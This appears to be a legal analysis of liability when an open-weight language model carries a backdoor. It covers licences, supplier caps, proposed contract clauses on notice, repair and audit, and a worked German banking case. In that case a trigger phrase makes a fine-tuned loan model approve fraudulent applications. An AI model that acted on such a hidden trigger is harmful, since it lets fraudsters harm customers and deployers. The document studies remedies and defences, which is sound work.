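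These terms bind the organisation that accepted the licence, but not other people the model harms. Under the EU directive, no contract can limit what a liable manufacturer owes an injured person. In Britain, a business can't exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. German law restricts exclusions of liability in standard terms, but it may treat a free licence as a gift, which would make the licensor liable mainly for deliberate or grossly negligent conduct.

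Few licences require users to install updates. An exception is CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, the original licence for Stable Diffusion, which requires users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. Only the licensor could enforce this requirement, and it rarely knows who is running an old version.

Suppliers of hosted models typically offer business customers an indemnity against copyright claims. The indemnity usually doesn't cover the cost of insecure code or a bad loan decision, and many suppliers cap their other liability at about a year's fees. Under such a cap, a customer paying $20,000 a year could lose $500,000 through a backdoor and recover only about $20,000, even if the supplier was at fault.

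### Clauses to ask for

A deployer can rarely negotiate with the developer of a free model, but it may be able to get better terms from an adapter, a cloud provider or a company that sells support. A promise that the model contains no backdoors would allow it to claim compensation, but neither side could check the promise in advance. Promises about records, warnings and repairs are easier to verify. These clauses are a starting point for a lawyer to adapt:

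| Subject | Suggested wording |
|---|---|
| Notice from the supplier | The supplier shall notify the customer within 48 hours of having reasonable grounds to suspect a backdoor. The notice shall identify the affected files by hash and recommend mitigations, even if no fix exists. |
| Notice from the customer | The customer shall report suspected poisoning to the supplier within two working days and shall preserve the model and relevant logs. |
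| Repair | Within 30 days of confirming a backdoor, the supplier shall provide a repaired version or explain in writing why it cannot. It shall state whether it retrained the model without the poisoned data or altered the existing weights. |
| Deadline for updating | The customer shall apply a mitigation within one working day and install the repaired version within 14 days. If its tests show a material loss of performance, it may delay installation while the mitigation remains in place, and shall review the decision every week. |
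| Modified copies | The supplier shall apply these terms to every adapted version it supplies, including when another company publishes the repair to the original model. |
| Audit | After a suspected poisoning, an independent auditor may inspect the supplier's data records and repair tests. The auditor shall report its findings without disclosing the data. |
| Liability | The supplier's liability cap shall not apply to losses that result from its failure to give notice on time. |

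The audit clause lets the customer find out, without seeing trade secrets, whether the supplier searched its data properly. The deadline for updating also protects the supplier, which might otherwise have to pay for harm that occurred months after it delivered a repair.

### A German lender that waits 90 days

Suppose a developer releases a free open-weight model on 10 December 2026. A German bank fine-tunes it to assess loan applications from its phone app and starts using it on 1 February 2027. A backdoor in the original model makes the bank's version approve any application that contains a certain phrase.

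On 1 March the developer publishes a warning and a repaired version. The bank plans to switch to the repaired version on 30 May, after 90 days of testing, and leaves automatic approval on until then. On 10 May a fraudster uses the phrase to borrow €20,000 in a customer's name. The bank pursues the customer for the debt and reports a default to a credit agency. She loses a mortgage offer, pays €6,000 more in interest on a later mortgage and develops a diagnosed anxiety disorder.

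The customer doesn't owe the €20,000, because she never agreed to the loan. Her best route to compensation is probably a claim against the bank under data protection law, for recording and sharing a false debt. The claim can cover the extra interest and her distress, and the bank has to prove it was not at fault. She may also have a claim for breach of contract, where German law again presumes fault.

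The bank's main defence would be that a new model needed testing. EU rules on banks' digital security, known as DORA, require deadlines for installing software patches and a procedure for missed ones. They do not set a universal number of days, and whether new weights count as a patch is arguable. Testing would explain why the bank kept the old model, but not why it let that model approve loans without human review for 70 days after the warning. The financial regulator, BaFin, could investigate the delay whether or not the customer sued.

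Product liability gives her a narrower claim. The directive treats a company that develops a product for its own use as a manufacturer, so it probably covers the bank. Her anxiety disorder counts as damage under the directive, and she could claim the resulting treatment costs and lost earnings. The €6,000 is a separate financial loss, so the directive probably doesn't cover it. The bank could also argue that a loan system's errors aren't the kind of safety defect the directive covers.

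The customer's claim against the developer is more doubtful. If the developer released the model outside any commercial activity, it is exempt. If it used the free model to sell other services, the exemption may not apply, and a court would have to decide whether model weights alone are a product. The developer would point out that it had supplied a repair, which the bank failed to install. The directive's recitals support that defence against liability for missing updates, but they don't clearly protect the developer from liability for the original backdoor. If the developer is liable, the bank's delay doesn't reduce what it owes the customer. If the developer had released the model a week earlier, the older German law would apply to this claim, even though the new law applied to the bank.

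The bank could try to recover its losses from the developer, but the licence and German law on gifts would make that difficult. The bank's own delay would also count against it. The bank could also sue the fraudster if it could find them.

| Claim | Main legal basis | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Customer against bank | Data protection and contract law | Whether the bank can show that it took enough care after the warning |
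| Customer against bank | Product liability | Whether a loan error is a safety defect, and which losses result from her illness |
| Customer against developer | Product liability | Whether the free weights are a commercial product, and whether anyone could have found the backdoor |
| Bank against developer | Licence, negligence or a share of the compensation | How far the licence's exclusions hold, and how much the bank's delay reduces its claim |

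The AI Act's high-risk duties would not apply to these events because they take place before December 2027. If the bank launched the same system in 2028, it would be the provider and would have to act immediately on the warning. Leaving the system on for 70 days would then be very hard to defend. The act does not itself give the customer a right to compensation, but a breach of it could help her prove that the system was defective.

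The Cyber Resilience Act may already apply through the phone app. Noerr reports that the Commission's final guidance includes advice on when banking apps count as products. If this app is a product and one of its functions needs the loan system, the bank would have to report the attack within 24 hours of learning that the fraudster had exploited the backdoor.

If the bank had instead bought the fine-tuned model from an adapter, the developer's repair would not have changed the adapter's copy, and the bank might have had nothing to install. The bank could then argue that the adapter caused the delay by failing to apply the repair to its copy, and a contract with a clear deadline would make that claim much stronger. The bank would still have to explain why it left automatic approval on.
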